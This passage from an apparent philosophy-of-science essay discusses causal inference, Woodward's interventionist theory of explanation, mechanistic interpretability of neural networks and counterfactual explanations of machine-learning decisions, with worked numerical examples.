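This procedure depends on causal assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, which derives from Reichenbach's principle and says that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can give us further information about it. Another is faithfulness, the assumption that no independence is due to a numerical coincidence. The runner whose extra meals exactly offset the calories he burns violates it. Verma and Pearl cite a proof that, under reasonable assumptions, such exact cancellations have probability zero. The proof is less reassuring for systems that compensate for disturbances, such as thermostats, because they normally produce near-cancellation.

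The simplest version of the procedure also assumes causal sufficiency. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) defines a set of variables as causally sufficient if it includes every direct cause that two of its members share. Verma and Pearl do without this assumption by adding two-headed arrows to their graphs for hidden common causes. But the more possibilities one allows, the fewer arrows the data can determine.

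### Selecting cases on a common effect

Two variables can also be correlated in a set of records when neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Suppose that half of a college's applicants are good at music, half are good at mathematics, and the two talents are unrelated. The college admits everyone who is good at one or both. Among its students, half of the musicians are good at mathematics, but all of the non-musicians are, since they would not have been admitted otherwise. Musical students are therefore worse at mathematics on average than the other students.

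Both talents cause admission, and they are correlated because we look only at people who were admitted. Holding a common effect fixed can create a correlation, whereas holding a common cause fixed removes one. This is why data can contain evidence of a v-structure, in which two unlinked variables a and c both have arrows into b. Verma and Pearl prove that, for any set of variables that includes b, such a graph does not imply that a and c are independent given that set.

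Selection can reproduce the figures in the worked example. Suppose X and Y are two separate coin tosses, and a clerk records 82% of the cases in which they agree and 18% of the cases in which they differ. In the clerk's records, X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree 82% of the time. Setting either one has no effect on the other, so both interventions give 0.5, as they do when Z causes both X and Y. To tell selection from a common cause, one would have to look at the cases the clerk left out.

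Intervening does not help if cases are selected afterwards. An experimenter who sets X to 1 in every case and then consults the clerk's records will find Y = 1 in 82% of the recorded cases and wrongly conclude that X causes Y. A drug trial can fail in the same way if its analysis includes only the patients who stay until the end.

### A real effect and a common cause together

It is also possible that X causes Y and that Z causes both. Let Z be a coin toss that X copies with a 10% error rate. In 40% of cases Y copies X exactly, and in the other 60% it copies Z with a 25% error rate. X and Y are still each 1 half the time, and they still agree in 82% of cases. If we set X, however, the part of Y that depends on Z is 1 half the time whatever we do:

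- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Changing X from 0 to 1 therefore raises the chance that Y = 1 by 0.4. Merely comparing the cases with X = 1 to the cases with X = 0 would give a difference of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which overstates the effect by 60%. Most arguments about cause and correlation in medicine and the social sciences are probably about structures like this one, where people dispute the size of an effect as well as whether it exists.

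Someone who has measured Z can work out the 0.7 without intervening. Among the cases with X = 1, Y is 1 in 85% of those with Z = 1 and in 55% of those with Z = 0. Because X copies Z, 90% of these cases have Z = 1, which makes the plain average 0.82. Under an intervention on X, Z would be 1 only half the time, so she weights the two groups equally and gets 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.7. Statisticians call this adjusting for Z.

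The adjustment is correct here because Z is a common cause and there are no others. It gives the wrong answer if Z lies on the path from X to Y. Suppose again that Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with a 10% error rate. Adjusting for Z gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which suggests that X has no effect, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82. Since the records are the same as when Z causes both, deciding whether to adjust requires knowledge from outside the records, such as that barometers do not change the air pressure.

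### Why the shadow does not explain the pole

A barometer reading fails to explain a storm because the two have a common cause. The length of a shadow fails to explain the height of a flagpole for a different reason, which is that the pole causes the shadow. The flagpole is the harder case for Hempel's model, because here the derivation uses a genuine law and is perfectly valid. If H is the pole's height, S the length of the shadow and A the angle of the sun above level ground, then

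S = H / tan A

and any two of the three determine the third. Only the derivation of S from H and A seems to explain anything. Hempel put this preference down to "pragmatics", meaning that it reflects what people find illuminating and not an objective difference between the two derivations.

*Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward 2022) first gives the interventionist answer to why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Shortening the pole changes the shadow, and so does replacing the sun with a lamp at another angle. But if someone changes the shadow by putting up a barrier that blocks the light, neither the pole nor the sun changes. We can therefore use the derivation of the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle to predict what would happen to the shadow under various interventions. We can use the reverse derivation to work out the pole's height,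 but not to find out how to make the pole taller.

Woodward objects to the simpler approach of telling causes from effects by which comes first, although the shadow does appear a moment after the light reaches the pole. He argues that we often judge the direction of causation without knowing the order of events, and that some variables, such as a country's quarterly output, cover too long a period to have a clear order. He also thinks that time order would not have persuaded Hempel, who knew that some derivations run from earlier to later events and others from later to earlier, but asked why that should matter to an explanation. The interventionist can answer that only one direction is useful for changing things.

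The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described an apparent counterexample in which someone builds a pole to cast a shadow of a certain length. The desired shadow seems to explain the pole's height, but on Woodward's view the cause is the builder's intention, which existed before the shadow.

### Finding the direction without intervening

People nevertheless seem able to tell, without experimenting on flagpoles, that a flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Woodward proposes that they rely on two features that causal relationships usually have. Researchers can look for both features in observational data.

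One principle for finding the direction of causation is that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. Suppose we observe poles of various heights (H) at various times of day, and find that height and sun angle (A) are uncorrelated but each correlates with the length of the shadow (S). Suppose also that either H and A cause S, or S and A cause H. In the second case, S and A would be causally unconnected and so should be uncorrelated, but they are correlated. Over a day, they would also have to vary together in exactly the way that keeps each pole's height constant, and nothing would explain that coincidence. So H and A cause S. The daily change in sun angle is in effect a soft intervention on the shadow's length, and the pole's height does not change with it.

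Woodward applies the same reasoning to a gas, whose pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. In a rigid container in a heat bath, the volume and temperature cause the pressure. If the container instead has a movable piston with a weight on top, the weight fixes the pressure, and the pressure and temperature cause the volume. Across many containers of either kind, the two causes would be uncorrelated. The direction of causation therefore depends on the set-up as well as the law. This seems to explain Hempel's difficulty better than pragmatics does, since he was looking for the asymmetry in the law alone.

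These examples have three variables. When there are only two, X and Y, researchers in machine learning test whether the supposed cause is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. They assume there is no common cause and that the other influences, U, add to the effect of X, so that Y = f(X) + U. They fit the best curve for predicting Y from X and test whether the errors are independent of X. Then they do the same for predicting X from Y. If the errors are independent in only one direction, they infer that causation runs that way. Woodward reports that these methods have accuracies of around 70 to 80% on data sets where people already agree about the direction, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, researchers using such a method on German weather data correctly infer that altitude affects rainfall.

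That is well above chance but far from what two interventions would achieve. The method also cannot identify the causal direction when f is a straight line and both X and U follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because the errors are then independent in both directions. The worked example has a similar symmetry, since X and Y disagree in 18% of cases whatever the value of X, and also in 18% whatever the value of Y.

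The other feature is invariance. A causal relationship should continue to hold when the values of the cause change, whereas the reverse relationship usually won't. Suppose that X causes Y, as in the first row of the table, and that something raises the share of cases with X = 1 from 50% to 80%. Y still copies X with an 18% error rate, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) stays at 0.82, but P(X = 1 | Y = 1) rises from 0.82 to about 0.95. If Y causes X and the share of cases with Y = 1 rises to 80% instead, P(X = 1 | Y = 1) stays at 0.82 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) rises to about 0.95. If Z causes both and the share of cases with Z = 1 rises to 80%, both probabilities rise to about 0.88. An observer could therefore tell the three structures apart by comparing records from before and after the change, if she correctly assumes that the change affected only the initial coin toss.

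The economist Kevin Hoover has applied this idea to the money supply and the price level, which are correlated. Economists disagree about which causes the other. Hoover assumed that some shifts in Federal Reserve policy acted like interventions on the money supply. If money caused prices, the relation between them should have stayed stable through those shifts. According to Woodward, Hoover found that it did not, and he found evidence that prices affect money instead. His conclusion depends on the assumption about the policy shifts, which is itself a causal claim.

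### Is the link between independence and direction contingent?

Woodward describes these features as part of what in the world supports claims about causal direction, not only as aids to inference. He uses them to argue against Hempel and Price, who think the direction comes at least partly from us. In *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, Elliott and Lange accept that statistical independence may be excellent evidence of causal direction, but deny that it makes causation run one way and not the other. They think any link between independence and causal direction is contingent at best.

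They imagine that someone blows up various flagpoles during the day and that, by coincidence, the heights of the poles we observe end up correlated with the angle of the sun. The poles presumably still cause their shadows. Their other example, which does not depend on coincidence, is an imaginary world where two kinds of particle, "p-ons" and "q-ons", pop into existence at two special places. One law sets the chance of a p-on appearing at the end of each ten-second interval, and another sets the chance of a q-on. Both chances vary over time, and they happen to rise and fall together. The appearances of p-ons and q-ons are therefore statistically dependent but causally unconnected, yet each particle still affects the paths of nearby particles in the ordinary causal direction.

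Elliott and Lange also argue that the statistics cannot refute someone like Hempel. He could agree that objective patterns track our judgments of direction and still hold that the direction comes from us. They suggest that an interventionist should instead appeal to whatever makes it true that intervening on fire would change smoke but not the reverse.

In *Responses*, Woodward (2022) says that the exploded flagpoles example rests on confusing frequencies with probabilities. Two variables can be independent and still be correlated by chance in a particular sample, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. He adds that inferring causes always requires combining probabilities with some causal information, such as the absence of a common cause, and cites Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

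He replies differently to the p-ons and q-ons. He agrees that his principles are contingent, but he does not see why they must hold in every possible world to be reliable in ours. He thinks our concept of causation developed in a world where causally unconnected things are mostly independent and interventions are often possible. If these features were systematically absent, it would be unclear what we should say about causes, or whether there were any. He also warns that imagining worlds proves too much. One could as easily imagine a world in which Y changes by coincidence whenever someone intervenes on X, and that would undermine the link between causation and intervention as well.

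This dispute matters little for discovering which way causation runs, because both sides allow that independence can be good evidence. Elliott and Lange seem to have the better argument about what causal direction is. Their particle world breaks Woodward's principle in only one respect, so it is hard to believe that our concept of causation no longer applies there. But Woodward can give up this use of the statistics and still answer Hempel, because whether the pole gets shorter when someone blocks its shadow doesn't depend on the statistics or on what anyone finds illuminating.

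## What makes one causal explanation better than another

Two explanations can both cite a real cause of the same event, and one can still be better. For Woodward, the better one answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On the interventionist account, an explanation must at least cite a cause. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, illustrates this minimum with Andrew, who sneezes whenever he steps into bright sunlight. An explanation of one of his sneezes needs a true generalization, that changing whether he is in direct sunlight changes whether he sneezes, and a particular fact, that he was in direct sunlight. Together they answer one such question, because they imply that he would not have sneezed in the shade.

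### Invariance and depth

To answer these questions, a generalization has to be invariant, meaning that it stays true when the things it mentions change. Woodward's example of one that fails is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes." To be invariant, it would require a penny to turn into a dime when someone put it in the pocket. Because a penny doesn't, the generalization can't explain why any particular coin is a dime, even though it stays true when unrelated things such as the weather change. Invariance gives Woodward the test for accidental generalizations that Hempel lacked.

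Invariance comes in degrees. Coulomb's law, like the equation for the plant's height, has limits, since it fails at distances so small that quantum effects matter. In a 2003 paper, Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward used degrees of invariance to define explanatory depth, so that one generalization gives a deeper explanation than another if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions.

Suppose a ball falls 20 metres and lands after about 2 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, two true formulas give this result:

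- t = √(2h / 9.8)
- t = √(2hR² / GM)

Here h is the height in metres, M and R are the mass and radius of the planet, and G is a constant. The first formula gives the ball's fall time from other heights near the Earth's surface. The second also gives its fall time on the Moon, about 5 seconds, and on an Earth of the same size but twice the mass, about 1.4 seconds. The second formula turns the planet's mass and radius into variables, whereas the first treats the planet as a background condition. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as one way to deepen an explanation.

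Two sets of equations can also differ in depth when they fit exactly the same observations. Woodward shows this with a system from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, in which two variables affect each other. For a made-up case with the same structure, take two rooms, each with its own heater and a duct that carries warm air into the other. If T1 and T2 are the rooms' temperatures above the outdoor temperature, and H1 and H2 are the heater settings, the structural equations might be:

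- T1 = H1 + 0.5 × T2
- T2 = H2 + 0.5 × T1

Solving these for the temperatures gives what economists call the reduced form:

- T1 = 1.33 × H1 + 0.67 × H2
- T2 = 0.67 × H1 + 1.33 × H2

Both pairs correctly predict the effect of turning a heater up or down. With H1 at 3 and H2 at 0, the rooms are 4 and 2 degrees warmer than outdoors. If someone then opens the first room's windows and holds T1 at 0, the structural equations correctly predict that the second room will also cool to 0, whereas the reduced form, read as a causal claim, implies that it will stay at 2. Blocking the duct into the second room changes only one number in the structural equations, from 0.5 to 0, but all four numbers in the reduced form. Woodward compares a system that meets this further condition to a machine whose parts can be changed independently. The structural equations give the deeper explanation because they still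 hold under interventions that the reduced form gets wrong.

These comparisons are easy because one range of interventions contains the other. Woodward offers no general way to measure such ranges, so his account doesn't determine whether the formula for the ball is deeper than the equations for the rooms. Depth also differs from breadth, because a generalization can describe many systems correctly but stop holding when someone intervenes on any of them.

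### Stability and proportionality

Woodward later added two more standards. The first is stability, the extent to which a causal relationship still holds as background conditions change. A shot to the heart at close range kills in almost any circumstances. In an example from David Lewis, a letter of recommendation wins someone a job in another city, where he meets his future wife, and they have children. The children would not have existed without the letter, so it is one of their causes. But this relationship depends on many other circumstances and would have failed if almost any of them had been different.

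The second standard, proportionality, requires a cause to be described in neither too much nor too little detail for its effect. In the usual example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" explains the peck better than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

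"Red" and "scarlet" both cite a cause, but Woodward prefers "red". He defines a proportional explanation as one that conveys the conditions under which the effect would have been different, without distinguishing between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. "Scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. A list of every shade would avoid that mistake, but it would distinguish scarlet from crimson even though the pigeon responds to both in the same way.

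If this is right, an explanation with less detail can sometimes be better, even for someone who knows all the details. That would give biologists, psychologists and economists a reason besides convenience not to describe everything in terms of particles.

### The choice of variables

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality does not favour "red" after all. Interventionists allow anything with at least two possible values to count as a variable, and the comparison above leaves open what the alternatives to "scarlet" and "red" are. She fills them in:

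- The target was scarlet rather than cyan.
- The target was red rather than some other colour.

Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing it from red to another colour. Each cause has two values, which match the two values of the effect. Both explanations therefore satisfy Woodward's definition, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the one that cites red. One can construct a low-level rival of this kind for any event by contrasting the exact state of the cause with another exact state that would have led to a different result.

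The scarlet-or-cyan explanation leaves out all the other colours, so Franklin-Hall considers a further requirement, exhaustivity, that the values of the cause should cover every way in which the effect could come about or fail to. But this favours explanations that are far too general. Suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. The most exhaustive explanation is then that the pigeon saw red *or* was fed *or* was tickled *or* had its cerebellum stimulated. By the same reasoning, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits should cite a single factor that covers foxes, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens, rather than a rise in the number of foxes, but no scientist explains anything this way.

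Stability seems to favor "red" over a long list of things that would make the pigeon peck, because each item on the list depends on different background conditions. Seeing red works only if there is enough light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell, so the list needs more conditions to hold than "red" alone does. But Franklin-Hall points out that the conditions can be built into the variable. Its first value covers every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck, and its second covers all the rest. This variable is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics, yet it leaves out what actually made the pigeon peck.

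She concludes that interventionists need to limit which variables are allowed, and she doubts the existing proposals. One is to require variables that correspond to "natural" properties in Lewis's sense, but Woodward wants to avoid metaphysics of this kind. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that we can already manipulate. What counts as a good explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time, and astrophysicists would have few good explanations.

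Woodward has since replied in papers on variable choice and on the autonomy of high-level explanations. He reformulated proportionality as a comparison. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation of a given effect that represents more of what the effect depends on. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is worse because it leaves out how the pigeon would respond to crimson or green. He also proposed standards for variables themselves, including that it should be possible to set each variable independently of the others. This suggests an answer to the long list. An experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, so colour and tickling should be separate variables. Separating them keeps all the information in the list and also shows which cause was present.

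Franklin-Hall anticipated part of this answer. If an explanation may include many variables, a more detailed one will usually count as better, because it also covers what would have happened if the connection between seeing red and pecking had been broken. Woodward's best response is probably his notion of conditional irrelevance. Given that the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks, so someone who wants to explain only the pecking loses nothing by leaving the shade out. A high-level explanation can therefore be as good as a detailed one for a particular question, but this doesn't show that it is better overall, which is what Franklin-Hall thought interventionists had promised.

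### Does a high-level variable cause anything?

The pigeon example also raises a more basic problem. The target's exact shade is a cause of the pecking, since changing it from scarlet to cyan would stop the pigeon. But nobody can change whether the target is red without changing its exact shade. The shade does not lie on the path from redness to pecking, because being scarlet is a way of being red, not an effect of it. So any change to the redness also changes another cause of the pecking, which violates Woodward's condition M4. It seems to follow that no intervention on redness is possible and that redness causes nothing.

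Philosophers say that redness "supervenes" on the exact shade, meaning that two targets can't differ in whether they are red without differing in shade. Many believe that mental states supervene on brain states in the same way. In what is called the exclusion problem, Jaegwon Kim argued that if a brain state is enough to make someone's arm move, her decision does not cause the movement. Interventionism seemed to avoid this conclusion, because changing people's decisions plainly changes what they do. In 2009, however, Michael Baumgartner argued that by Woodward's own definition it does not, because any change to the decision also changes the brain state, which affects the arm by a route that does not pass through the decision. If so, interventionists would have to accept Kim's conclusion.

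Woodward responded by amending the definition so that an intervention on X may also change the variables on which X supervenes, without those changes counting as confounding. A test of whether X is a direct cause also now holds fixed only the variables that could stay the same while X changes. He argues that the original conditions were meant for variables that can vary separately, such as air pressure and a barometer's dial. It makes no sense to demand that an experimenter hold the shade fixed while changing the redness. That demand would also exclude causes that nobody doubts. If a bank declines a payment because the total is over a limit, the total causes the refusal, even though no one can change the total without changing the price of some item.

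Under the amendment, no experiment can support the claim that redness is a cause in its own right, because every possible experiment would have the same result if redness did nothing and the shade alone produced the pecking. An interventionist can reply that there is nothing further to establish, because "redness causes pecking" only means that changing the redness in an otherwise unconfounded way changes the pecking. This reply is reasonable to someone who already accepts the interventionist account, but it won't persuade someone who shares Kim's view that a cause must itself produce its effect.

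Even under the amended definition, some high-level variables make poor causes. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, and doctors associate one kind with a higher risk of heart disease and another with a lower risk. The same increase in the total could therefore be associated with more or less risk, depending on which kind increased. Redness does not have this problem, because every shade of red has the same effect on the pigeon. Researchers who match a neural network to a simpler causal model have to check for the same problem, because each variable in the simpler model may correspond to many patterns of activation.

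### Processes and difference-makers

The causal process theory of Salmon and Dowe implies that the gardener's failure to water the plant caused nothing, and it has the same difficulty with many ordinary causes. Pulling a gun's trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring and the powder supply the energy that drives the bullet. A simple version of the theory therefore implies that pulling the trigger doesn't cause the shot. Dowe deals with such cases by adding a secondary relation, which he defines partly by what would have happened otherwise, and this makes his theory less different from Woodward's.

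Process theories also have trouble with relevance. In Hitchcock's example, a player chalks her cue, and some of the chalk passes to the cue ball and then to the ball it strikes. The chalk is part of a continuous process that ends with the second ball dropping into a pocket, but it does not explain why the ball dropped. On an interventionist account, the chalk is irrelevant because wiping it off would not have changed where the ball went.

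Woodward, however, needs to appeal to serious possibilities to avoid counting the failures of everyone else who could have watered the plant as causes of its death. A process theorist does not count any of these failures as causes.

The philosopher Michael Strevens combines the two approaches. As Jansson (2014) explains in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, Strevens takes relations of causal influence as given and then selects the influences that made a difference. He starts with a detailed description of how the event came about and removes or generalizes every detail that is not needed to entail the event. For the pigeon, one starts with the exact shade, finds that "red" is enough, and stops there. He also requires that what remains be causally unified, which is meant to exclude lists such as "red or tickled". Strevens therefore has a direct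 answer to the problem of level that Franklin-Hall raises against Woodward. However, he needs physics, or something else, to supply the underlying causal influences, and a standard for when causes are similar enough to count as unified.

Jansson's own objection applies to both Woodward and Strevens. When Newton published his theory of gravity, Leibniz denied that it explained anything, because it seemed to require bodies to act on each other across empty space. Newton replied, in effect, that his laws explained the motions of the planets even though he did not know the cause of gravity. Jansson thinks this was sensible. But if all explanation is causal, someone who is unsure whether he has found a cause must also be unsure whether he has explained anything. One answer is that Newton would have agreed that changing the mass of one body would change the motion of another, which is enough for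 causation in Woodward's broad sense. Jansson grants that this answer is initially somewhat plausible. It seems to fit Newton's words better than the alternative, because he could have known that mass makes a difference without knowing how.

### Mechanisms in organisms and networks

Many biologists and neuroscientists explain phenomena by their mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organization produces the phenomenon. Explaining how a neuron fires, for example, means describing how its ion channels open and close. Mechanists generally agree with interventionists that one discovers what a part does by changing it, but they also want an explanation to identify the parts and show how they fit together. An interventionist would count "pressing the pedal makes the car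 go faster" as an explanation, though a shallow one, whereas a mechanist would want to know what happens inside the engine.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex neural networks the way biologists study organisms. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated the image that most strongly activated each unit in the early layers and used these images to sort the units into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. They then traced the connections into the curve detectors and found that earlier units for simple line patterns fed into them. To check that the curve detectors did not merely respond to particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, one team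 member built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand. The copy's responses closely resembled those of the original, which has about 50,000 weights.

Kästner and Crook regard the copy as a severe test of the explanation. The copy is good evidence that the structure the researchers described can detect curves, but weaker evidence that the original network works the same way, because different circuits can give similar responses.

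Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

- Model-level: they concern the network itself, not the larger software system with its prompts and tools.
- Ontic: they refer to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they go step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
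- Falsifiable: a test could show that they are wrong.

The third property is more demanding than Woodward's account, which allows an explanation to skip steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more than correct predictions of the output. One program might multiply 6 by 7 through repeated addition, and another might look up the answer in a table. An explanation that describes addition correctly predicts both outputs but is true of only the first program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. An interventionist would also want the steps to keep matching after someone changes one of them, since two sets of values can match on ordinary inputs just because they are correlated.

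Philosophers disagree about whether a network has just one correct explanation of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour, although they accept that which explanation is most useful to a person depends on her concepts and purposes. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true way to divide a network into parts. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, used a second network to re-describe a layer of 512 units as more than 4,000 patterns of activation, each of which seemed to stand for one concept. With different settings, the method finds more or fewer patterns, and a broad concept may split into several narrow ones. Many researchers treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues reply that biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts. The interventionist standards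 partly support this reply, because two descriptions at different levels can both be right about what would happen under interventions, just as "red" and a full list of shades can both be right about the pigeon. But if two descriptions predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong.

### Is a trained network a mathematical object?

All of this assumes that a neural network has causes and effects inside it. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that strictly speaking it does not, because a trained model is a mathematical function, and the software that specifies it is abstract, since the same program can run on many different machines. The chips that run it have causes and effects, but people who ask why a model rejected a loan application are not asking about the hardware. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for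 XAI*, considers a related worry, that a network lacks the physical detail of a genuine mechanism. He answers that an explanation of a network can be treated as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that networks are mathematical objects, but point out that researchers study them by experiment more than by proving theorems.

Buijsman doesn't think this rules out interventionist explanations. He takes Woodward's conditions for an intervention, removes the word "cause", and finds that changes to a network can still satisfy them. One can set an input to a new value regardless of where it would otherwise have come from, and the change reaches the output only through the function the network computes. The output depends on the input in that a different input would have given a different output.

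Buijsman loses the direction of explanation. The input should explain the output and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can run both ways. Some programs take a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it, so it can also be true that a different output would have meant a specific different input. Some philosophers reply that many inputs usually give the same output, so a change in the output does not determine a change in the input. Buijsman thinks this reply fails, because these programs can single out one input once someone has defined "smallest". He appeals instead to the order of the steps. In any run, the computer needs the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output leaves the input unchanged.

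This answer seems right, but it weakens his claim that causal explanation is out of place, since it gets the direction from physical runs of the program. A researcher overwrites an activation on a running computer, and every machine that runs the program correctly will give the same result up to small rounding differences. So it is reasonable to speak of causes in a network, as long as the explanation is understood to cover all of these machines and not one in particular.

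Some explanations of networks really are mathematical. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her 3 children without cutting any. The explanation is that 3 does not divide 23, and no change to how she hands them out would have helped. He calls this explanation by constraint. Buijsman's example concerns three definitions of fairness for a classifier that sorts people from two groups into "positive" and "negative". The groups should have the same share of positive predictions, the same rate of correct answers among people who are really positive, and the same rate among those who are really negative. Apart from special cases, no classifier can meet all three. If a fraction b of a group is really positive, then

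share predicted positive = b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate)

Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second are really positive, the classifier will label 45% of the first group positive but only 24% of the second. It can label equal shares positive only if the same share of each group is really positive, or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which would make the predictions useless.

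Someone who wants to know why a classifier fails one of these tests could look for the responsible weights and change them. The formula shows that if b differs between the groups, changing the weights so that a classifier with any predictive value passes one test will make it fail another. The formula still answers a what-if question, because it shows that all three tests could be met if b were the same in both groups. But when b differs, arithmetic rules out every set of weights, and no intervention can change the arithmetic.

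## Explaining an output by changing the input

The input is the easiest part of a trained network to change. A researcher submits a different photograph, or fills in a form differently, and runs the network again. This shows what affects the network's output. People often want to know what affects the real-world outcome the network predicts, and confusing the two can be dangerous.

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that one method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which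 was so effective that a smaller share of them died than of other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatics die when treated in intensive care, 30% would die if treated at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly puts an asthmatic's risk at 5%, because that is P(death | asthma) under the hospitals' usual practice. But the decision to admit depends on P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which is 30%. Since hospitals treated few asthmatics at home, the records contain little evidence about that risk.

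Asthma, unlike a barometer reading, may really have affected the outcome that it predicted. It led doctors to give these patients more care, and the care saved lives, so asthma may have lowered their overall risk. The mistake is to rely on that effect while taking away the care that produced it. Caruana (2022) therefore considers such a model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Insurers presumably want to predict deaths under the care that patients already get.

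Neural networks were by far the project's most accurate models on some of the data, but they contained no rules that a person could read. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the network again. They worried more about patterns they hadn't thought of. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Changing an input reveals such a pattern only if someone thinks to change that input.

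Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients to train a model that is easier to inspect. It gives a risk score to each feature, such as age or asthma, and to a few pairs of features, then adds up the scores. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can delete the asthma score or change its sign, but she needs medical knowledge to see that the score is wrong for deciding whom to admit.

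### Predicting a cause from its effects

Models often predict a cause from its effects. Suppose a classifier receives one entry, which records whether a patient has a rash, and outputs "measles" if he does. In the world, measles causes the rash. In the computer, the entry for the rash causes the output "measles". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, keep these apart by distinguishing an object's true features from the values that someone feeds into the algorithm. The full chain is

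measles → rash → entry → output

Changing the entry for the rash changes the model's output but does not change the patient. A cream that clears the rash changes the entry and the output, but the patient still has measles. Only preventing the measles changes the disease, the rash, the entry and the output. The rash therefore explains the output but not the disease. Janzing and colleagues point out that one can determine how the inputs affect the output without knowing how the true features are causally related.

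In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi also set out to explain the algorithm, and they give three reasons why this is easier than explaining nature. A trained model is usually complete, meaning that only its inputs affect its output, so no hidden common cause can mislead the researcher. It is precise, because the same input always gives the same output. It is also forthcoming, because it quickly returns an output for any well-formed input. Researchers can therefore answer a what-if question about a model in moments, while a similar question in medicine might need an expensive or dangerous trial.

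Completeness covers only the inputs the model receives. A lender's model may not take race as an input but may take postcode, which often predicts race. Changing an applicant's race then does not change the output unless the causal model includes an arrow from race to postcode. So the answer to a question about racial discrimination can depend on facts about the world as well as facts about the lender's model.

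Even a model that always gives the right answer may be responding to the wrong thing. Watson and Floridi cite an image classifier that labelled farm animals perfectly on its training pictures and then mislabelled every horse in a new set. In the training pictures, every horse picture and no other had a small watermark, and the classifier had learned to respond to the watermark. Someone could have discovered this by editing the watermark out of a horse picture and checking whether the label changed.

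### "Had your income been higher"

A bank's model declines Mr Jones's loan application. He earns $32,000, is 45 and has a degree. The bank tells him that it would have granted the loan if he had earned $35,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a type that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions. It states a change to some inputs that would have changed the output if the other inputs had stayed the same.

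White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, use the example of Mr Jones to examine the two purposes of counterfactual explanations, which are to help a person understand a decision and to show them how to get a different one. Programs usually find a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision. Designers choose how to measure the size of a change. They tend to favour small changes to few inputs, and many rule out impossible advice, such as becoming younger.

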